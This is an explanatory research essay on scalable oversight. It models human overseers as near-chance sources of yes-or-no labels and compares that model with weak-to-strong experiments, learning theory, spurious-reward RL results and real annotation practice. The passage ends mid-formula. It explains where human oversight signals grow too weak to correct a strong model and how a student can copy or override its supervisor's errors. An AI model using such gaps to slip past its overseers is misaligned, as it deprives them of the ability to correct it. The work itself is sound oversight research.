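# Binary noisy-label models and the feedback human overseers actually give

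## Modelling a human overseer as a source of noisy yes-or-no labels

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems when their supervisors cannot fully check the work. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then steer it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's outputs and further training makes the kind they rated highly more frequent. This depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which they mostly can for a short email. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million lines of complicated code, where people cannot reliably say whether the program does what the user asked or is safe to run. Ansh writes in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that supervised learning relies heavily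 on labellers who are more capable than the model, and that naive supervision achieves less the further the model surpasses them.

The overseer is the person who judges an AI system's output, or a weaker model standing in for that person. In one simple model of an overseer who struggles to judge the outputs, each output is either good or bad, and the overseer gives a verdict, a one-bit judgement of which it is. The verdict is wrong with probability η, the flip rate. In the 
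simplest version, η is the same for every output and each flip is independent of the rest. An overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad has η = 1/2 and is right half the time, which is chance level when half the outputs are good. An overseer who does slightly better has accuracy 1/2 + ε, where ε, the advantage, is small. With ε = 0.02, 52 verdicts in 100 are right. A learner can still extract the truth from such labels, but it needs a great many of them.

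The model combines two separate claims, that the overseer supplies only a single bit and that the overseer's mistakes are random.

### Weak models in place of weak humans

To study the supervision of superhuman models before such models existed, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They first trained the small model on true labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, and its performance gave a rough ceiling on what the large model could do on the task.

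A student that merely copied its supervisor would end up no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped for more, because a large model has already learned a good deal about language, and perhaps about the task, before it sees any of the labels. The weak labels need only draw out what is already there. When the student does end up better than its supervisor, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

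PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has closed half the gap and the PGR is 50%. In a side experiment on classifying photographs, the supervisor, an old image model called AlexNet, scored 56.6%, the ceiling was 74.9% and the student reached 64.2%, for a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that later repeated the language experiments, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of zero. To get a PGR above zero, the student has to disagree with some of the supervisor's labels.

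The experiment was only partly a test of noisy yes-or-no labels. The main study had three settings, and the labels differed in each.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues converted 22 existing datasets, on subjects including ethics, common sense, science and sentiment, into binary problems. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one answer that was either correct or incorrect. They balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%. They trained the student on the supervisor's soft labels, meaning the probability it gave to each class, rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so the labels distinguished a 51% "correct" from a 98% one.

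In the chess setting, the task was to find the best move in a puzzle, and the weak label was the move to which the small model gave the highest probability. This label is not binary, and it resembles a demonstration more than a judgement.

The third setting was reward modelling, the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. The data came from the training of ChatGPT. Each item contained a conversation, two replies and the human labeller's choice between them. The weak label was the small model's probability that the labeller preferred the second reply. The "true" label in this setting is therefore the human labeller's choice.

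The results were best on the language tasks, where the labels were most like verdicts and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%, but adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective raised it to nearly 80%. This loss mixes the weak label with the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.4 while the student's prediction rounds to "correct". With the weight that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the training target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, which favours the student's answer over the supervisor's. The method rounds the upper half of each batch of predictions to "yes", which makes sense when half the true answers are yes. Burns and colleagues note that this balancing is practical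 only when there are few possible labels.

In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% with supervisors not far below their students. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The reward modelling result deserves more weight than it usually gets, because reward modelling is the only one of the three settings that copies a real step in how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues say they could not explain why the results for reward modelling and the language tasks differed.

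EleutherAI replicated the experiment with two small open models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion, and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was too slight to be convincing. Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from it when the gap in model size was this modest. The basic effect therefore looks solid for language tasks, while the large boost from the confidence loss is less well established.

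Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may differ in kind from the errors of small models. They worry especially that a future model, which will know a great deal about how humans think and make mistakes, may find human errors easy to imitate, whereas the students in their experiments had no particular skill at imitating small models. They tested the extreme case by adding the supervisor's label to each prompt, which made copying trivial. The average PGR with ordinary training fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. In another test, they replaced the weak model's labels with true labels, flipped at random until their accuracy matched the weak model's. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels.

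Those two tests are a problem for the binary model. A student can learn a lot or almost nothing from equally accurate labels, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern it can learn, and the simplest version of the model doesn't represent such patterns. Burns and colleagues note that their own supervisors' errors depended on the example, which made them harder to deal with than uniform noise. Their experiment also wasn't mainly about labels close to chance, and their appendix gives 60% accuracy as an example of very bad weak labels. Assuming that an overseer is only 51% or 52% accurate goes further, and needs to be justified by evidence about people.

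### Why human verdicts might approach chance

The argument starts from the limits on what a person can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that calculators, search engines and AI assistants extend these limits but do not remove them, because organising the check itself becomes too much for a person as solutions grow longer and more complex. Machine-checked proof gives strong guarantees, but many important tasks are hard to formalise. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) remark in passing, without measuring it, that even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate how well language models perform.

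The claim that overseers' labels are near chance, and not just unreliable, needs a further argument. Presumably overseers still catch blatant errors, and training on their feedback makes those errors rarer. Among the remaining outputs, good and bad ones look alike to overseers, so their verdicts are close to guesses. The prediction therefore concerns the hardest cases and does not imply that an overseer's overall accuracy will fall to 50%.

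Tests of non-experts on expert questions give some idea of how accurate overseers are without help. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, the participants got 55% right (95% confidence interval 51% to 58%), where chance was 50%. Their advantage over chance, about 0.05, is small but probably real. The researchers chose questions they expected laypeople to find hard, so the result shows how people perform on questions beyond their expertise but is little evidence of how often overseers face such questions.

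After questioning an AI model, the same people reached 71%, below the 75% that the model scored alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, reports a longer study closer to real oversight. The 106 freelancers in that study saw a model's answer to each of 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They finished at 73% to 74%. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who approved all of them unread would have done slightly better. A score far above 50% can therefore show no overall gain from checking, because 50% is the right benchmark only when good and bad cases are equally common.

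A more recent experiment has that balance. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, so chance accuracy was again 50%. In one condition, each participant questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, true or false. Accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 49% after. In another condition, participants read a debate between two copies of the model, each defending one statement, and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

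The starting figures are partly an artefact, because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the general topic. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed has a reason to pick the false statement about American policy towards them, and is more likely to pick it than the true one. An average near 50% can therefore come from two groups who lean in opposite directions, each fairly predictably. The debate result shows that accuracy also depends on what people have in front of them when they judge, so near-chance accuracy need not be a fixed property of the person.

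### What an overseer can record besides a verdict

In these human studies, participants picked one of two options and said how confident they were. Oversight also allows other feedback formats, meaning other kinds of response that an overseer can be asked to give. To illustrate these formats, suppose the question is how long a passenger must wait for the 16:30 bus after a train journey that starts at 14:40 and lasts 95 minutes. An AI system answers that 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, that the train arrives at 16:15, and that the wait is 25 minutes. The first two statements are right, but the wait is 15 minutes.

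The verdict on this answer is "wrong". In a pairwise comparison, the overseer instead chooses the better of two answers. The other answer might claim, for example, that the train arrives at 16:35 and the passenger misses the bus. The first answer is better because a traveller who relied on it would at least catch the bus. Yes-or-no labels would record both answers as "wrong" and lose this difference.

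A critique states what is wrong with the output and where, for example that the last step is mistaken because 16:15 to 16:30 is not 25 minutes. If the overseer also writes "15 minutes", that is a correction. A rationale gives the reasons or evidence for the overseer's judgement, for example that they added the journey time themselves, also got 16:15, and then counted the minutes to 16:30. Critiques and rationales often overlap, but a rationale explains the judgement rather than faulting the output, so an overseer who approves an answer can still give one. Partial credit replaces the single verdict with a graded or part-by-part score, here two statements out of three.

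All of these give more information than "wrong", and in this example all of them are accurate, because anyone can check the sum. An overseer who could not do the arithmetic might write an equally fluent critique that blames the wrong step, so longer feedback is not necessarily more informative.

This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether the people who oversee AI systems give more than yes-or-no verdicts, which would make the binary model an inaccurate description of practice. The second is whether the additional feedback matters for learning. It matters only if comparisons, critiques, reasons or part marks still carry usable information about the truth in cases where the same overseer's yes or no is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

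## What the model predicts when labels are barely better than chance

Learning theorists call the simplest binary model random classification noise. In it, each label is flipped independently at a single rate η below 1/2. Diochnos (2026) credits Angluin and Laird with proposing it in 1988, in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. At η = 1/2, no learner could get a useful predictor out of the labels, as Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. For flip rates just below 1/2, the theory gives the number of labels a learner needs.

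### The cost in labels

Suppose the learner is choosing among candidate rules for telling good outputs from bad ones. It can't observe how often a rule is wrong, only how often the rule disagrees with the overseer's labels. They disagree when the label is right and the rule is wrong, or when the label is wrong and the rule is right. For a rule with true error rate R, this gives

disagreement = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

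Disagreement rises with R whenever η is below 1/2, so the best rule is still the one that disagrees least. But the noise multiplies every difference between rules by 1 − 2η, or 2ε. If the overseer is 51% accurate, a perfect rule disagrees with 49% of the labels and a rule that guesses disagrees with 50%, so a 50-point difference in true error becomes a one-point difference in disagreement.

When labels are 51% accurate, it takes a large sample to distinguish a perfect rule from guessing. Out of 100 labels, the perfect rule agrees with 51 on average and guessing with 50, but chance typically moves each count by about 5. Out of 10,000 labels, the averages are 5,100 and 5,000 and the typical fluctuation is 50, so the gap is twice the fluctuation. If the overseer is 55% accurate, 400 labels give the same separation. The 51% case has one fifth the gap and needs 25 times as many labels, because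 sampling error falls only with the square root of their number. In general, the number of labels needed grows like 1/(1 − 2η)², or 1/(4ε²), where η is the probability that a label is wrong and ε = 1/2 − η.

Diochnos proves a precise version. Take N candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and let the learner pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of that rule is below e, provided the number of labels m satisfies

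m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (e²(1 − 2η)²)

With a million candidate rules, a target error of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 3,500 labels if all of them are correct, 350,000 if they are 55% accurate and 8.75 million if they are 51% accurate. These numbers are sufficient but often more than necessary. Sharper analyses reduce the dependence on the target error, but they can't remove the noise factor. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a lower bound with the same (1 − 2η)² in the denominator, which applies even to a learner that receives its examples as quantum states.

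The learner doesn't need to know the flip rate η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of exactly η, so the lowest disagreement rate any rule achieves on a large sample estimates η. In principle, a developer could therefore measure how unreliable an overseer is without any labels known to be correct. This works only if the errors are random. If an overseer regularly mistakes confident prose for correctness, the rule "confident prose is good" may fit the labels better than the correct rule does, and the overseer will look more reliable than they are.

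Another way to use noisy labels is to correct the penalty that the learner pays for each prediction. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive a correction that also covers different flip rates for the two classes. When the rates are equal, the corrected penalty is

[(1 − η) × penalty if the label is right − η × penalty if the label is wrong] / (1 − 2η)

At 51% accuracy, this is 25.5 times the first penalty minus 24.5 times the second. The result is correct on average, but each label shifts the total by a large amount in one direction or the other, and only a very large sample evens out these shifts. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels wrong, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy, but labels that are 60% accurate are still much better than the ones at issue here.

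### Information per label

Information theory gives the same picture without reference to any learning method. A correct yes-or-no label on a balanced set of cases carries one bit. A label with flip rate η carries 1 − H(η) bits, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

is the uncertainty that the noise adds. H reaches its maximum of 1 at η = 1/2 and is flat there, so a small step away from chance barely reduces it. For a small advantage, the information is approximately 2ε²/ln 2 bits.

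| Accuracy | Flip rate η | Labels needed, relative to correct labels | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 25 | 0.029 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 100 | 0.0072 |
| 52% | 0.48 | 625 | 0.0012 |
| 51% | 0.49 | 2,500 | 0.0003 |

At 51% accuracy, 3,500 labels supply at most about one bit. The two measures differ by a constant factor because one compares sample sizes in a guarantee and the other is a ceiling on what any method could extract. Both are quadratic in the advantage over chance. If an overseer is right 51% of the time on one question and 60% of the time on another, each answer to the second carries about a hundred times as much information. A different feedback format could therefore help a great deal even if overseers remained unreliable.

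### Errors that depend on the input

Overseers find some outputs harder to judge than others, so in practice the flip rate varies. The Massart noise model allows this, as long as the rate stays below 1/2 on every input. Diochnos considers this model more realistic than a uniform rate because human experts also find some cases harder than others.

Labels can easily be better than chance overall but worse than chance on some kinds of output. Suppose half the outputs are straightforward and half contain a subtle flaw or a surprising truth, and that an overseer is right on 90% of the first group and 12% of the second. Overall accuracy is 51%, but on the second group, additional labels only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

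An adversary who can replace the example as well as its label does even more damage. Diochnos gives a proof, originally by Kearns and Li, that no learner can guarantee an error below e if such an adversary controls a share e/(1 + e) of the examples. For a target error of 10%, that share is about 9%, and the attack is more harmful than random label flips at a rate of 49%. The adversary picks an input on which two plausible rules differ and presents it with the wrong label exactly as often as it appears with the right one in the unaltered examples. The learner then cannot tell which rule is true, however many examples it sees.

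### Wu and Sahai's theorem

In weak-to-strong training, the student may be able to copy its supervisor's mistakes. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) uses a simplified mathematical version of the experiment by Burns and colleagues to examine whether the student can still succeed when the accuracy of the supervisor's labels approaches chance. The supervisor learns from n correctly labelled examples, then labels m new ones yes or no, where m is much larger than n. The student trains only on those m labels.

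Both models receive each example as a list of numerical features, with far more features than there are training examples. A few features vary a lot from one example to the next, and the rest vary little. The true label is the sign of one of the high-variance features. The supervisor has a subset of the student's features, and in its version the high-variance ones stand out less. Since the student has all the supervisor's features, it could reproduce the supervisor's rule perfectly, including its mistakes.

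Each model takes a weighted sum of the features and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. With more features than examples, many different weightings fit all the training labels exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, a standard training method, reaches the same weighting if it starts from zero. This weighting favours loud features, because a small weight on a loud feature changes the total as much as a large weight on a quiet one. To fit the wrong labels too, the model spreads tiny weights over a huge number of quiet features. Their contributions largely cancel out on a new example, so memorising the errors can be harmless. This is the "benign overfitting" of the title.

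The supervisor has too few examples, and its loud features are too faint, for this to work well. Most of its rule points in irrelevant directions, and its accuracy tends to 50% as n grows. A small part of the rule still depends on the true feature, however, so its verdicts lean very slightly towards the truth. What happens to the student depends on λ, the ratio of true signal to noise in the rule it learns:

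student accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

The accuracy is 50% at λ = 0, 75% at λ = 1 and about 97% at λ = 10.

Wu and Sahai prove that there are two phases. If m grows faster than a certain power of n, λ grows without limit and the student's accuracy tends to 100%. If m grows more slowly than that, λ shrinks to zero and the student ends up guessing, like its supervisor. To state the threshold, let the student have n^p features, of which n^r are loud, and let the loud ones account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. With a subscript w for the supervisor's values and m = n^u, the student succeeds when

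u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

For example, if n = 10,000 and the student has p = 2, r = 0.5 and q = 0.9, it has 100 million features, and its 100 loud ones vary about 250 times as much as its quiet ones. If the supervisor has p_w = 1.7 and the same r and q, it has about 6 million features, and its loud ones vary only 16 times as much as its quiet ones. The threshold is then u = 1.2, or about 63,000 weak labels. The theorem describes the limit as n grows, so this number gives only the rough scale of the threshold.

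The proof also connects the result to the simpler theory, because the number of labels needed again grows as the inverse square of the supervisor's advantage. The student can detect the signal in m labels unless that advantage is as small as roughly 1/√m, the size that luck alone would produce. An advantage of 0.01 therefore requires well over 10,000 labels.

Wu and Sahai set independent label noise aside as one of the "more trivial" sources of weak labels. The features don't predict this noise, so a student that cannot represent it has no pattern to imitate. In their own setting, the supervisor's errors follow a learnable rule, which makes the student's success more surprising and more fragile. They expect, but do not prove, that a student given enough labels will copy the supervisor if the supervisor's irrelevant directions are moderately prominent in the student's features, or if labels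 come to far outnumber features. More labels could therefore eventually do harm in this setting, although they always help under random noise.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real models. Wu and Sahai argue that fine-tuning resembles fitting a linear model when it changes a network's weights only slightly. Their simulations were small, with n = 50 and the number of weak labels, m, between 50 and about 160. The supervisor's accuracy was close to chance, and the student improved as m grew but did not jump suddenly to perfect accuracy. They also assume that the truth lines up with a single loud feature, and say that without this the jump would be between two intermediate levels of accuracy.

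In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) bound how far the student's error can fall below the supervisor's, in terms of how much the two models disagree. They conclude that the supervisor should be good to begin with. This is compatible with Wu and Sahai's result because the bound is loose when disagreement is large. In Wu and Sahai's successful phase, the student matches every label in its training set but disagrees with the supervisor on almost half of all new examples. The practical question is whether a real student would disagree with its supervisor that often.

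### Soft scores and many classes

A supervisor's numerical scores convey confidence that a yes or no leaves out. In Wu and Sahai's binary setting, training the student on these scores instead of yes-or-no labels changes only constants and does not move the boundary between the two phases. This result is for one linear model in the limit of large n, and a constant factor can still matter a great deal to someone who pays for labels.

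The label format matters more when there are many classes. Suppose that each example belongs to one of 100 classes. A standard label names the correct class, so 1,000 labels provide roughly ten positive examples per class. Under multi-label supervision, the weak supervisor instead answers yes or no for each of the 100 classes, and about half of these answers are "yes". Wu and Sahai prove that a student can learn the many yes-or-no tasks under the same conditions as a single one. They then argue, less formally, that the student could use such labels to pick the right class. In some regimes, this would work even though every weak answer is close to a guess, while training on the same number of examples with clean, one-class labels would fail.

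The comparison fixes the number of examples but not the amount of feedback. A clean label that names one class in 100 carries at most 6.6 bits, while the weak supervisor gives 100 answers per example. Supplying those answers would take a human overseer much more work. Still, the result shows that accuracy per answer is a poor guide to the value of feedback when the number and arrangement of answers also vary.

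### Where the assumptions are reasonable

The theory of random noise assumes that each item gets one bit of feedback and that errors take a stated form. It also assumes that items arrive at random from a fixed source, so neither the learner nor the overseer chooses them.

These assumptions are reasonable for a large queue of short, separate questions with definite answers, such as whether a message is spam or a photograph shows a particular animal. They fit better if many people each judge a few items, since one person's habits then affect only a small part of the data. They may also suit a final approval step where the only record is "accept" or "reject". They fit much less well when an overseer reviews a long program or proof and can look at parts of the work and ask about them.

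How much a one-bit answer helps depends heavily on the question. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and at least one is wrong. A verdict of "wrong" on the whole proof does not help locate the mistake. An overseer who can reliably say whether everything up to a given step is correct can find the first mistake with ten questions, by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Servedio notes that Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded this branch of learning theory, already considered sources of information beyond random labelled examples. Learning theory therefore does not require the restriction to random examples, which is a choice made for a particular analysis.

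### Gains from feedback that contains no information

Reinforcement learning experiments from 2025 show that a model's improvement after training on a near-chance overseer's feedback is not reliable evidence that the overseer judged well.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers problems with known solutions, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program's check with a coin toss when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Coin-toss rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised it by 21.4. Rewards for matching a wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

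Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse. The Qwen gains also shrank on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the effects of the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen model's existing habit of working through problems in Python code without running it. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. After training on uninformative rewards, the share of answers using code rose above 90%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even if every answer had used code and accuracy on those answers had stayed at 60.9%, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from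 coin-toss rewards.

The first version of the paper offered hypotheses about how random rewards could strengthen a model's habit, but left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, but it can reach the lower one. Random increases therefore go through in full while some decreases are cut off, so on average the model does more of what it already tended to do.

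Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes evidence that the Qwen model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. But the review also reports work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to be a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

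Some of the improvement may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards but found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, so their initial ability was probably underestimated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

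*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that does not rely on Qwen or on memorised problems. In one experiment, an OLMo model received random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of text. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The rewards carried no information in either case, so the difference had to come from the prompt and from what the model could already do.

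*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, and the evidence supports that. The lesson for near-chance feedback is the same whatever the cause. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers train on uninformative rewards as a control and test several model families. An experiment with 51% accurate verdicts needs the same control, with the same model trained on the same items but with coin tosses in place of the verdicts. Only improvement beyond the control's is evidence that the overseer contributed anything. On MATH-500, even perfectly correct rewards beat coin-toss rewards by only 7.7 points.

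## What people who oversee AI systems actually record

Published descriptions of how developers collect feedback directly test the assumption that an overseer supplies a single bit. They are mostly about annotators, whom developers hire to judge or improve outputs for training.

### Rankings, grades and edited answers

For InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained by RLHF, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this dataset had 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a ranking of nine can carry up to 18.5 bits of information.

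The reward model received these rankings as pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and for each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Splitting the ranking loses little, because the 36 pairs together still determine the order. But they all come from one person's single judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together. A count of binary labels can therefore greatly overstate how much people recorded.

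A ranking leaves out how much better one answer is than the next. Meta's annotators recorded this for *Llama 2* (2023). They chose between two answers and then graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The company collected over 1.4 million such comparisons and used the grade in training by subtracting a margin m inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse − m)

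A stronger grade meant a larger m, so the reward model had to put more distance between the two scores.

Labels with lower grades were also harder to reproduce. On comparisons about safety, Meta's safety reward model matched the annotator's choice 94.3% of the time when the grade was "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for the lowest grade. Part of that decline may reflect the limits of the reward model, but annotators also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different. A binary label omits the grade, and with it the annotator's indication of which choices were close to guesses.

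For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept a four-level scale and added an editing step. Annotators could edit the preferred answer or tell the model how to improve it, so some prompts had three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. When the model used tools such as a search engine, annotators compared two candidates for each message. They chose one, or edited one if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from the result.

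Meta used less of this record in training than it had for the previous generation. It removed the margin from the loss because the benefit had diminished as the data grew, and used the grades only to discard pairs rated below "better". It kept the edited response as a third answer, without any statement of what was wrong with the second. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice.

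### Written feedback

Two datasets that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in 2025 show that training can treat similar records differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair of responses. The annotators chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both responses as invalid. They also explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. Tasks in science and programming went to people with relevant degrees or work experience.

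The conventional reward models were trained on the grades alone, without the justifications. The researchers kept the three grades that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result. They left ties in the published dataset but did not use them to train the reward models. The loss gave more weight to stronger preferences, so it preserved some of the information in the grades.

The grades depend partly on who collects them. In the subsets from one annotation company, the averaged grades clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while in the subset from another company they clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the second company's prompts were easier.

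Instructions also affect what annotators record. Annotators of code had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements picked the correct solution in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, where guessing scores 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the benchmark's exclusive focus on correctness. If they are right, the score is little evidence of whether the annotators could tell working code from broken code, because they were judging more than correctness.

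For the companion dataset, *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on 81,642 responses. Each comment ran from 50 to 250 words and opened with a five-level grade, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Other annotators then rewrote responses to address the comments, and 14,461 of these responses went into training. One model learned to write such feedback and another learned to edit responses using it, so no step reduced the comments to a number.

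Filtering still removed some comments. The researchers kept the three comments per response whose opening grades were closest, because outliers in their early data tended to be mistaken. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but if a flaw is hard to see, the one annotator who finds it may give the outlying grade, and the filter would then delete the most useful comment.

### Criteria written in advance

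A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rubrics that score several qualities separately and "atomic" rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Either kind can apply to a finished answer or to each step of the reasoning behind it. Marking individual steps can reveal that a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning.

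According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria for judging responses to them. Six specialists wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), which trains models for travel planning and research writing. Their handbook required every criterion to be a single assertion that someone could check independently, with an explicit condition for passing.

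These experts do not judge the outputs that the model produces during training. They state beforehand what a good output would contain, and another model usually applies the criteria. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

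where cⱼ is the mark on criterion j and wⱼ its weight. A binary pass-or-fail reward is the special case with one criterion. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets only one essential criterion therefore earns as much as an answer that meets only one important and one optional criterion. The learner receives the same number in both cases and no indication of what was missing.

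Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric during training, and 34.8% when the judge also saw the physicians' criteria. Rubrics that a language model derived from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, and rubrics written without reference answers reached 32.0%. Qwen models can improve even on random rewards, so the differences between these runs are more informative than any single score. The test scores answers against physicians' rubrics, which probably favours training on rubrics.

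### Records that really are one bit

Some oversight produces a single bit. A chat product records one when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. The maintainer of a software project either merges a proposed code change or does not. Reviewers often comment on the change as well, but a dataset of merge decisions would omit their comments.

Yes-or-no questions can also be a deliberate choice. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, they asked contractors for an overall score from 1 to 7 and answers to 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output made up facts or contained violent content. They had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but replaced that question with the narrower ones because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

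In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged whether a language model had corrected its earlier answer. They agreed much better on a two-way distinction than on a five-level scale, so the analysis uses the two-way version. The five-level scale recorded more detail, but much of the extra detail depended on who was judging.

Rubric marks are often verdicts too. To check an automatic marking method, *RAR^2* (2026) had two experts judge responses against individual criteria, and a third settled disagreements. The experts could answer "pass", "fail" or "drop", with "drop" meaning that the criterion should not count for that response. The binary model may describe one of these marks quite well, but the overseer's full record contains many marks.

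### How far annotators agree

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77.3%. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

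Researchers often state agreement as kappa (κ), which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the research reports, κ was 0.428, and it ranged by subject from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a κ of 0.89, but the figures are not comparable because that version of κ penalizes small differences in grade only lightly, and the researchers had already removed outlying grades and items with large disagreements.

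These numbers are hard to reconcile with near-chance, independent errors. If two annotators each flip the true label with probability η, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − η)² + η²
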